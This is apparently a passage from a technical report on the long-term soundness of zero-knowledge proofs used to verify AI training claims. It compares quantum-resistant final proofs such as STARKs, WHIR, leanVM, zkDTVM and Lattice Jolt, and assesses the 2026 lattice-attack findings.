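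That reassurance is weaker for quantum computers, because a government could build one in secret. Suppose an archive uses SLH-DSA in 2030 to renew an ECDSA timestamp from 2027. Anyone with a secret quantum computer in 2029 could have made a false proof, forged a timestamp dated 2027, and submitted both for an honest renewal. A root printed in a 2027 newspaper would rule this out.

A perfect timestamp shows only that the proof existed in 2027, and somebody still has to judge whether forgery was possible then. New evidence about secret machines can only move the cut-off earlier, so a proof that looked safe in 2033 might look doubtful in 2036. If the weakness behind the Ethereum Foundation's recent warning about Tornado Cash is in BN254, even a timestamp from 2027 is too late.

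Gondrom and colleagues note that algorithms can lose their security "before this has been publicly known". They recommend keeping at least two evidence records that use different hash functions and come from authorities with different signature schemes. This protects the date but doesn't make the wrapped proof harder to forge.

### Proving the claim again

A developer that keeps its records can avoid the question of the cut-off date by making a new proof with whatever system people trust in 2036. RISC Zero says a prover needs at least the compiled program and its inputs. For a full training run, those inputs would include

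- the training data in its original order, and the random bytes used in the commitments
- the starting weights and every random seed
- the settings and exact arithmetic, including how each number was rounded.

The developer would probably also keep intermediate states of the model, so that many machines could prove different stretches of the run at once. At four bytes per token, ten trillion tokens take up 40 TB. If the weights and the optimiser's working values need 12 bytes per parameter, one saved state of a 13-billion-parameter model takes up 156 GB, and a thousand take up 156 TB. The tokens and saved states would fit on about ten 20-terabyte hard drives, which cost little compared with a large training run. Proving the run again would cost far more.

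Developers may resist keeping the records mainly because of the data and weights in them. Thieves could copy these, and copyright holders could ask a court for access to them. A developer whose original claim was false would also have a strong reason to get rid of the records, and could use a privacy law that requires deletion as an excuse. A treaty could require developers to keep the records under seal, but inspectors would have to check the seals for years.

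The narrower claims that zkVMs can handle today are much easier to prove again. To show that no training file was on a banned list, the developer needs only the files' fingerprints and the random bytes in its commitment. The fingerprints of a million files take up 32 MB, and the developer can keep them after deleting the files.

### A proof from 2027, disputed in 2036

Suppose a developer makes that claim in March 2027. It publishes a SHA-256 commitment to its list of fingerprints and a RISC Zero proof that none of them is on the banned list. In 2036 the model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, and a court asks whether a banned dataset was in the training data. Suppose also that the first quantum computer known to break BN254 appeared in 2033, and that investigators suspect a government had one in 2031.

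| What the developer did in 2027 | What the court can do in 2036 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| published a wrapped proof without a reliable date | check the pairing equation | no evidence, since the proof could be a forgery from 2031 or later |
| gave the inspector the STARK | run the STARK verifier again, in milliseconds | the proof stands if its hash functions and conjecture do |
| published a wrapped proof and deposited the STARK with a registry | fetch the STARK, compare hashes, run the verifier | same as above, but no evidence if the file is gone |
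| had a newspaper print a root that covers the wrapped proof | follow 20 hashes to the printed root | the proof stands if nobody could forge it in March 2027 |
| kept the fingerprints and random bytes | ask for a new proof | the new proof replaces the old one, if the developer still has the records |

The dated proof is about four years older than the earliest suspected machine. If the developer had made the same claim in late 2030, the margin would be a few months, and the court would have to weigh intelligence reports about secret laboratories.

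The court's rules could also exclude the dated proof. Ivezic reports that a draft from the US standards agency NIST would disallow quantum-vulnerable algorithms after 2035, although the draft doesn't cover how courts should treat old evidence. Ivezic distinguishes between accepting proofs that were valid when issued and requiring them to pass the current verifier. A wrapped proof from 2027 could satisfy only the first policy, so the parties should choose a policy before they rely on such proofs.

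The developer could have combined the archive and the timestamp with almost no extra work, by having the root printed in the newspaper cover the whole archived file. If the archive then lost the STARK, the court would still have the dated wrapped proof. If someone found a practical attack on RISC Zero's STARKs in 2032, the printed root would show that the archived STARK predated the attack.

Neither precaution would help if the guest program contained an error like the ones Trail of Bits found in Google's. The court would need a new proof from a corrected program, and the developer could make one only if it had kept its records.

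## Quantum-resistant final proofs that could replace the wrapper

RISC Zero's 217 kB STARK is small enough for an inspector to check on an ordinary computer. But blockchains and slow devices need smaller proofs, and anyone relying on a proof for many years will want a higher level of proven security than that STARK offers. Several groups are trying to meet both needs without pairings, and much of the pressure on them comes from Ethereum.

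### What Ethereum asked for

An Ethereum validator, one of the computers that vote on new blocks, checks a block by rerunning its transactions. Gold (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #1*, set out the Ethereum Foundation's plan to let validators check proofs of the block instead. Each validator might check three proofs from different zkVMs, so that a bug in one wouldn't be enough to get a false block accepted. Gold's main requirements were:

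- a proof of at most 300 KiB (307 kB), without a wrapper that uses a trusted setup
- 128 bits of security, or at least 100 in the first months
- proving within 10 seconds for 99% of blocks, on hardware that costs at most $100,000 and draws at most 10 kW

Validators would check these proofs on their own computers and pay no gas, much as an AI inspector would. Three proofs of 300 KiB every 12 seconds come to about 0.6 megabits per second, which a home connection can handle.

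The rule against trusted setups excludes both Groth16 and PLONK with KZG. It doesn't require quantum resistance, so SP1's STARKs comply even though a quantum computer could break the elliptic curve in their memory check. The 128-bit target may be harder for SP1 to meet, because an ordinary computer could break that curve in roughly 2^108 operations.

By December 2025, zkVMs could prove 99% of blocks in under 10 seconds on the target hardware, according to Kadianakis. The Foundation then turned to security and set three milestones for 2026:

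| Deadline | Proven security | Largest proof | Other requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of February | | | add the proof system to soundcalc, the Foundation's security estimator |
| end of May | 100 bits | 600 KiB | a short description of the recursion |
| end of the year, later early December | 128 bits | 300 KiB | a formal argument that the recursion is sound |

Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis (2026), in *zkEVM Security Sprint*, moved the last deadline forward and asked each team for a detailed paper on its design. They point out that a zkVM can be unsound even if every component is sound, because its security also depends on how segments, memory and recursion fit together. Succinct currently assumes that security doesn't fall as proofs pass through more recursion steps, and the last milestone would therefore replace that assumption.

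Published figures give a rough idea of how close the teams are to the targets. RISC Zero's proofs are small enough for the last milestone, but their 50 queries give only about 50 bits of security at the Johnson bound. L2BEAT puts SP1 Hypercube at 98 bits, two short of the May target. AntChain reports figures within both December limits for zkDTVM, a newer system. These comparisons don't replace the Foundation's own review, which also covers the design papers.

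### Making the last proof smaller

At 100 bits of proven security, the recursion table in the earlier example needed 84 queries and 341 kB. Only the last proof in a recursive chain reaches the verifier, so the prover can choose settings for it that would be too slow for the thousands of proofs before it.

One of these settings is the rate. If the prover makes each column sixteen times longer instead of four times, a query at the Johnson bound gives two bits of security instead of one, so 42 queries are enough. Each of the seven Merkle paths in a query grows by two hashes, which raises the data per query from 4,064 to 4,512 bytes, but the total still falls to 190 kB. The prover has to encode and hash four times as many values, but only for one proof.

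More grinding also shrinks the proof. At the original rate, each extra bit replaces one query and saves about 4 kB. Going from 16 to 26 bits would save 41 kB and take about 67 million hashes, or 3 milliseconds on a graphics card that computes 25 billion hashes per second. But every further bit doubles the work, so 40 bits would take the same card 44 seconds.

A larger change is to replace FRI with WHIR, a protocol that Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev published in 2024. In each round, FRI shrinks the polynomial and its list of values by the same factor. In the example, the first polynomial has 2^18 coefficients and 2^20 values, and the next has 2^14 coefficients and 2^16 values. The rate stays at 1/4, so every round needs all 84 queries. WHIR can shrink the polynomial by the same factor of 16 while only halving the list. The rate then drops to 1/32 and next to 1/256, so each query in a later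 round is more likely to detect cheating.

WHIR treats the polynomial as one in many variables. For example,

3 + 5x + 2x² + 7x³

equals 3 + 5u + 2v + 7uv when u = x and v = x². Setting u to a random number α leaves (3 + 5α) + (2 + 7α)v, which has half as many coefficients. FRI's even-odd folding gives the same result. A polynomial with 2^18 coefficients has 18 such variables.

The verifier also keeps track of a claim about the polynomial f, written as a sum over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1:

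Σ w(b) · f(b) = σ

The weights w are public. With suitable weights, such a sum can express the claim that f has a particular value at a particular point. One round of WHIR then works as follows:

1. The prover sends a short polynomial h, which gives the sum as a function of the first variable. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = σ, picks a random α, and makes h(α) the new target. This is one step of the sumcheck protocol. Three more steps fix three more variables and leave a polynomial g with 2^14 coefficients and a target τ.
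2. The prover commits to 2^19 values of g in a new Merkle tree.
3. The verifier picks a random point z₀, usually outside that list, and the prover sends y₀ = g(z₀). Near the Johnson bound, a list can be close to several polynomials, and this answer ties the prover to one of them.
4. The verifier opens 84 random positions in the old tree. Each opening contains 16 values of f, from which the verifier computes the value yᵢ that g should have at a point zᵢ.
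5. The verifier picks a random γ and combines the claim about g from step 1 with all the claims g(zᵢ) = yᵢ. The result is a single new sum with the target τ + γy₀ + γ²y₁ + …, and the next round starts from there.

FRI would look up each queried position in g's list, so the same queries run through every round. WHIR instead carries the values forward in the sum, so the next round can use fewer, fresh queries. Once the polynomial is small enough, the prover sends all of it and the verifier checks the last sum directly.

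| Round | Coefficients | Values in the list | Bits per query | Queries in WHIR | Queries in FRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^18 | 2^20 | 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 2^14 | 2^19 | 2.5 | 34 | 84 |
| 3 | 2^10 | 2^18 | 4 | 21 | 84 |

WHIR's lists are longer, and so are its Merkle paths, but the folding data still falls from 121 to about 82 kB.

The other 220 kB in the example comes from opening rows in the four main trees. WHIR can reduce this part too, because it lets the prover pack the whole table into one long polynomial with one tree. The prover then uses sumcheck to prove that the table follows its rules. JaggedPCS does the packing when the columns have different lengths. In the example, 84 openings of 128 packed values each would take about 86 kB.

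Even with all these methods, a hash-based proof is still hundreds of times larger than a Groth16 proof. Merkle paths account for much of that size, and a better structure is unlikely to replace them. *Merkle Trees Minimize Verifier Complexity in the ROM* (Patel, 2026) proves that if a commitment to n values uses its hash function only as a black box, a deterministic verifier needs at least on the order of log n hashes to check one value. Merkle trees match this bound up to a constant factor, though the bound applies to the verifier's work and not directly to the proof's size.

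### leanVM and the price of proven security

leanVM is a small zkVM that Ethereum developers are building for one job. Validators now sign blocks with an elliptic-curve scheme whose signatures take 96 bytes. The planned hash-based signatures take about 3,000 bytes, so leanVM proves that it has checked many of them and the network passes on only the proof.

leanEthereum's *leanVM* gives proof sizes with WHIR at two rates. The figures date from May 2026 and come from an Apple M4 Max laptop processor. The right-hand column assumes a proximity-gaps conjecture of the kind that suffered the disproofs of November 2025.

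| Task | Rate | Proven security | With the conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 1,550 signatures | 1/2 | 338 KiB | 176 KiB |
| Check 1,550 signatures | 1/4 | 228 KiB | 126 KiB |
| Merge two proofs of 700 signatures each | 1/2 | 293 KiB | 157 KiB |
| Merge two proofs of 700 signatures each | 1/4 | 194 KiB | 102 KiB |

Relying on proven security instead of the conjecture nearly doubles the proof's size, as it does with FRI. It hardly slows leanVM's signature checking, which drops from 969 to 961 signatures per second at a rate of 1/4. Merging two proofs slows down more, from 0.43 to 0.56 seconds at a rate of 1/4 and from 0.43 to 0.7 seconds at 1/2. Lowering the rate from 1/2 to 1/4 makes the proof for 1,550 signatures a third smaller but the prover 27% slower.

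leanVM uses the proven settings by default and reaches about 124 bits. The limit comes from its hashes, which have 248 bits, and finding a collision takes about the square root of the number of possible hashes. At a rate of 1/2, the proof for 1,550 signatures exceeds the December limit of 300 KiB. At 1/4, both proofs in the table are well within that limit but still four bits short on security. That makes leanVM a useful sign of what is possible, although it doesn't prove Ethereum blocks and isn't competing for the milestone.

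In November 2026, Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake announced that leanVM had passed end-to-end formal verification, a mathematical proof that the code does what its specification requires, according to the Taiwanese news report *以太坊leanVM完成形式化驗證 後量子轉型目標提前至2028年底* (品傳媒, 2026). Formal verification addresses the kind of bug that broke Plonky3's FRI verifier, which no calculation of security bits would have caught. It can't show that the hash function is secure or that the specification is correct. Drake also set a target of December 2028 for making all of Ethereum quantum-resistant, moved up from the Foundation's previous target of 2029.

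An inspector couldn't move a RISC Zero guest program to leanVM unchanged, because leanVM's design follows Cairo rather than RISC-V and programmers write for it in a special language. A program that checks a developer's compute log would have to be rewritten and then searched for errors again.

### From Poseidon to standard hash functions

The simple structure that makes Poseidon and Poseidon2 efficient to prove might also help an attacker. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* argues that cryptographers have studied these hash functions far less than standard ones, and that proof systems which depend on them are not the conservative choice their developers claim. a16z crypto develops a competing system, but the criticism applies to RISC Zero and SP1, which both use Poseidon2 for recursion. The article also reports that the Ethereum Foundation recently decided to move away from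 these functions. The leanVM figures above predate that decision.

Standard hash functions such as SHA-256 and BLAKE3 take more work to prove because they operate on individual bits, but cryptographers have spent decades trying to break functions of this type. Their 256-bit outputs would also give 128 bits of collision security, which would remove the limit that holds leanVM at 124 bits.

AntChain OpenLabs, part of the Chinese company Ant Group, has built zkDTVM, a zkVM based entirely on BLAKE3. Goodtech's *AntChain publie un logiciel open source anti-quantique* describes the first version, which runs ordinary RISC-V programs and needs no trusted setup. AntChain tested it on 10,000 real Ethereum blocks. One NVIDIA RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, took 4.29 seconds per block on average and 8.26 seconds at the 99th percentile. The proofs are smaller than 250 kB and have 128 bits of security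 against ordinary computers.

Those results would meet Gold's limits on time and size with a single card, so a standard hash function no longer seems to rule out fast proving. But zkDTVM is an unaudited alpha version, and AntChain advises against using it for anything important. Formal verification and zero knowledge are still to come. Without zero knowledge, the proofs don't hide the witness, so a developer with secret weights has to wait.

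Other groups avoid the extra work of proving bit operations by changing the field. In a *binary field*, addition is the same as XOR, a bit operation that hash functions use constantly, so hashing takes fewer steps to prove. Ordinary processor arithmetic becomes harder to prove, because integer multiplication involves carries that a binary field doesn't have. a16z crypto gives this as one reason it expected a hash-based version of its zkVM Jolt to need more memory and larger proofs.

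LayerZero announced a hash-based backend for Jolt Pro, its extension of Jolt, on November 29. The backend uses binary fields, and LayerZero expects it to be at least as fast as its lattice-based backend, though with larger proofs. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro* that an open-source prototype is available but that LayerZero has not named the hash function or a deployment date. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026), Justin Thaler, who has led Jolt's development, says that Jolt's own hash-based version is nearly complete and that its proofs will take several hundred kilobytes.

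Another candidate is Microsoft Research's Magnetar. Srinath Setty, known for the proof systems Spartan and Nova, presented it in October. Potts (2026), in *Proof-based general-purpose computing with Magnetar*, promises large gains in speed. Before using Magnetar for a training claim, an inspector would want to know whether its quantum resistance comes from hash functions or from lattices, because developments in the past few weeks have affected the two very differently.

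### Commitments from lattices

A lattice-based commitment replaces the Merkle tree with a matrix multiplication. The public parameter is a random matrix A, and the prover commits to a vector s with small entries by publishing t = A · s modulo some number q.

A small example has the single row (12, 45, 71) and q = 97. The commitment to (1, 0, 1) is 12 + 71 = 83. The vector (15, 0, 0) also gives 83, because 12 · 15 = 180 ≡ 83 (mod 97). Anyone can find such alternatives with school algebra, so the verifier must accept only vectors with small entries. If the entries can only be 0 or 1, (1, 0, 1) is the only vector that gives 83.

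Real commitments compress long vectors, so other short vectors with the same commitment must exist, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. If a cheater had two short vectors with the same commitment, s and s′, their difference would be a short vector with A · (s − s′) = 0. Finding such a vector is the *short integer solution* problem, or SIS. In the module version, Module-SIS, the entries are polynomials instead of single numbers, which makes the matrices much smaller and the arithmetic faster.

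As with commitments on elliptic curves, the sum of two of these commitments is a commitment to the sum of the vectors. A verifier can therefore combine many claims into one without a Merkle path for each, so the proofs can be smaller than hash-based ones. However, the prover has to keep the combined vectors short, because the commitments are no longer secure if the entries grow too large.

Lattice Jolt, from a16z crypto, is the main zkVM of this kind. It replaces Jolt's elliptic-curve commitment, Dory, with Akita, a lattice commitment that LayerZero developed with a16z crypto and two American universities. It needs no trusted setup, and the target is 128 bits of security under the Module-SIS assumption. Its proofs are smaller than 100 kB, less than half the size of RISC Zero's.

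It is also fast. a16z crypto measured over 2 million cycles per second on a MacBook's main processor and over 10 million with its graphics processor. In Starknet's 2025 benchmarks, SP1 ran at about 90,000 cycles per second on a 24-core server without a graphics card. Starknet's tests are more than a year old and ran a different program, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. Even at 10 million cycles per second, proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model would take about two months.

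Jolt's prover needs about 200 bytes of memory per cycle, so a billion cycles take about 200 GB. A single RISC Zero STARK of that length would have taken about 7 TB at the rate RISC Zero measured in 2023. Many runs that once had to be split into segments and combined through recursion would fit on one large machine.

a16z crypto also gives a technical reason why hash-based systems struggle to reach 128 bits. In those systems, a cheater's chance of a lucky random multiplier is roughly n/|F|, where n is the size of the statement and |F| the number of elements in the field. For a billion steps and a 128-bit field, about 30 bits are lost and fewer than 100 remain. For Lattice Jolt the chance is about log(n)/|F|, so only about five bits are lost. Hash-based designers can get around this by using a larger field, as leanVM does with about 2^155 elements, but the prover then has more work to do.

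Lattice Jolt could also wrap existing STARKs. By the earlier estimate for RISC Zero, checking a STARK in an ordinary guest program takes about 20 million cycles, which Lattice Jolt could prove on a laptop in about ten seconds. But the proof would shrink only from 217 kB to just under 100 kB, and its soundness would depend on lattices as well as hash functions. A developer who trusts lattices might as well run the original program in Lattice Jolt.

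For now, neither use would hide the private data behind a training claim, because the published version lacks zero knowledge, which a16z crypto says a companion paper will add.

### Whether the attacks of 2026 reach these systems

AI systems found two attacks on lattice cryptography in the second half of 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a quantum-resistant signature standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

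HAWK's security depends on the *lattice isomorphism problem*. Its public key describes a disguised version of a very simple lattice, and the secret key removes the disguise. Akita starts from a random matrix with no simple lattice behind it, so the HAWK attack doesn't apply to Module-SIS. The attack does show that an AI model can find in days what expert reviewers missed in two years, which is a reason to be careful with any recent assumption.

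The results Anthropic published on November 30 come much closer. They include a quantum algorithm for problems on *module lattices*, the structured lattices that the encryption standard ML-KEM and signature standard ML-DSA use. EconoTimes' *a16z Urges Broader Post-Quantum Defenses After Anthropic Presents Algorithm* (2026) notes that the target problems include Module-SIS, the basis of Akita.

CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a new review group of cryptographers, gives the running time as roughly

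n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the degree of the polynomials, and the rank k is the number of polynomials per vector in the underlying lattice. Ignoring k and all constants, this is 2^64 for n = 256 and 2^81 for n = 512. Doubling n would roughly double the exponent if the attack were exponential, so larger polynomials now add much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had thought.

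However, the ignored factors are enormous. CIRG found that the new method would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks are much faster but still infeasible. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the new method has an advantage only at extremely large degrees, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers, and none on unstructured lattices even with a quantum computer.

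Thaler says that the estimates for Lattice Jolt are also unchanged, and that its settings could change if the attack improves. Thaler leads Jolt and so has an interest in the answer, but CIRG, of which Thaler is a member, reached a similar conclusion about the standards. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. Otto (2026) says in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is now somewhat less confident in structured lattices over the long run.

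The public warnings that followed in December mainly concern older cryptography. Chowdhary (2026), in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings*, reports that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the US National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant systems. CIRG likewise advises against waiting, because a quantum computer could break existing systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. That argument counts against wrapping proofs over BN254, not against replacing the wrapper with a lattice-based proof.

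A proof that depends only on standard hash functions still seems the safer choice for a training claim that a court might examine in 2036. If Module-SIS were broken, someone could forge proofs, just as they could if BN254 were broken, although the data behind old zero-knowledge proofs would stay secret. Saving about 100 kB is a poor reason for an inspector to take that risk.

A developer could also provide both kinds of proof. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and Ethereum's plan for several zkVMs has a similar rationale. Lattice Jolt and RISC Zero both run RISC-V programs, so a developer could compile the same source code for each and send two proofs, about 320 kB in total. A forger would have to break both systems. However, the developer would have to prove the computation twice, and an error in the shared source code would still affect both proofs.

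### Checking STARKs directly on a blockchain

Even a smaller final proof would be expensive to check in an Ethereum contract at today's prices. At the minimum charge of 40 gas per nonzero byte, a 100 kB proof would cost about 4 million gas before the contract did any computing, compared with about 270,000 for a complete Groth16 check. After the planned rise to 64 gas per byte, the same 100 kB proof would cost 6.4 million.

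*Full L1 On-Chain ZK-STARK+PQC Verification on Solana* (Yano, 2025) presents a STARK verifier that runs on the Solana blockchain, which has its own limit of 1.4 million compute units per transaction. In 100 runs on a test network, checking a proof took 1.1 million units on average and always stayed within the limit. Most of the engineering went into hashing and memory. The verifier calls Solana's built-in SHA-256 function, and users upload the proof beforehand in pieces of up to 900 bytes. Yano later published the software as *solana-pqzk-fullchain* (2026).

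The proof was only 4,437 bytes, so the computation it covered must have been very small. Even RISC Zero's shortest permitted table would give a proof of about 144 kB. Yano found that the computation needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its size, at about 249 units per byte. If that held for a 217 kB zkVM proof, it would take about 240 uploads and then 54 million units to check, which is the full limit of 39 transactions. A contract might split the work that way, but it would be far less convenient than one Groth16 check.

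Starknet has always relied on STARKs. It settles on Ethereum with unwrapped STARK proofs and spreads the cost of each one over many transactions. StarkWare's *Understanding the Quantum Threat* presents this as an advantage over networks with pairing-based proofs. Contracts on Starknet can also check STARK proofs using Integrity, a verifier written in Cairo and maintained by Herodotus.

Ethereum may eventually do the same for everyone. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Proof Aggregation Proposal Leaves Key Verification Mode Unfinished* (2026) describes a draft by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Thomas Coratger. Transactions would use 96-byte entries to list the cryptographic checks they depend on, and a block with such transactions would contain one recursive STARK covering all the checks. If those checks could include a zkVM's STARK, a contract could rely on that proof without paying for all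 its bytes, and the main reason for the wrapper would disappear. One of the draft's key modes can't work under its current rules, so developers who need cheap verification on Ethereum still have to wrap.

### The options side by side

Only the first two rows involve a wrapper. SP1's STARK is the one unwrapped option in the table that a quantum computer could forge.

| Final proof | Size | Trusted setup | Main assumption | Zero knowledge | Maturity |
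|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 wrapper (RISC Zero, SP1) | 260 bytes | one per circuit | pairings on BN254 | yes | in wide use |
| PLONK wrapper (SP1) | 868 bytes | one, reusable | pairings on BN254 | yes | in use |
| RISC Zero STARK | about 220 kB | none | hash functions and an unproven conjecture | by design, without a written proof | in use |
| SP1 STARK | about 1.3 MB | none | hash functions and discrete logarithms | no | in use |
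| leanVM | 190 to 350 kB | none | hash functions | not needed for public signatures | formally verified, for Ethereum signatures only |
| zkDTVM | under 250 kB | none | BLAKE3 | planned | unaudited alpha |
| Hash-based Jolt | several hundred kB | none | hash functions | unclear | nearly complete |
| Lattice Jolt | under 100 kB | none | Module-SIS | planned | released in 2026 |
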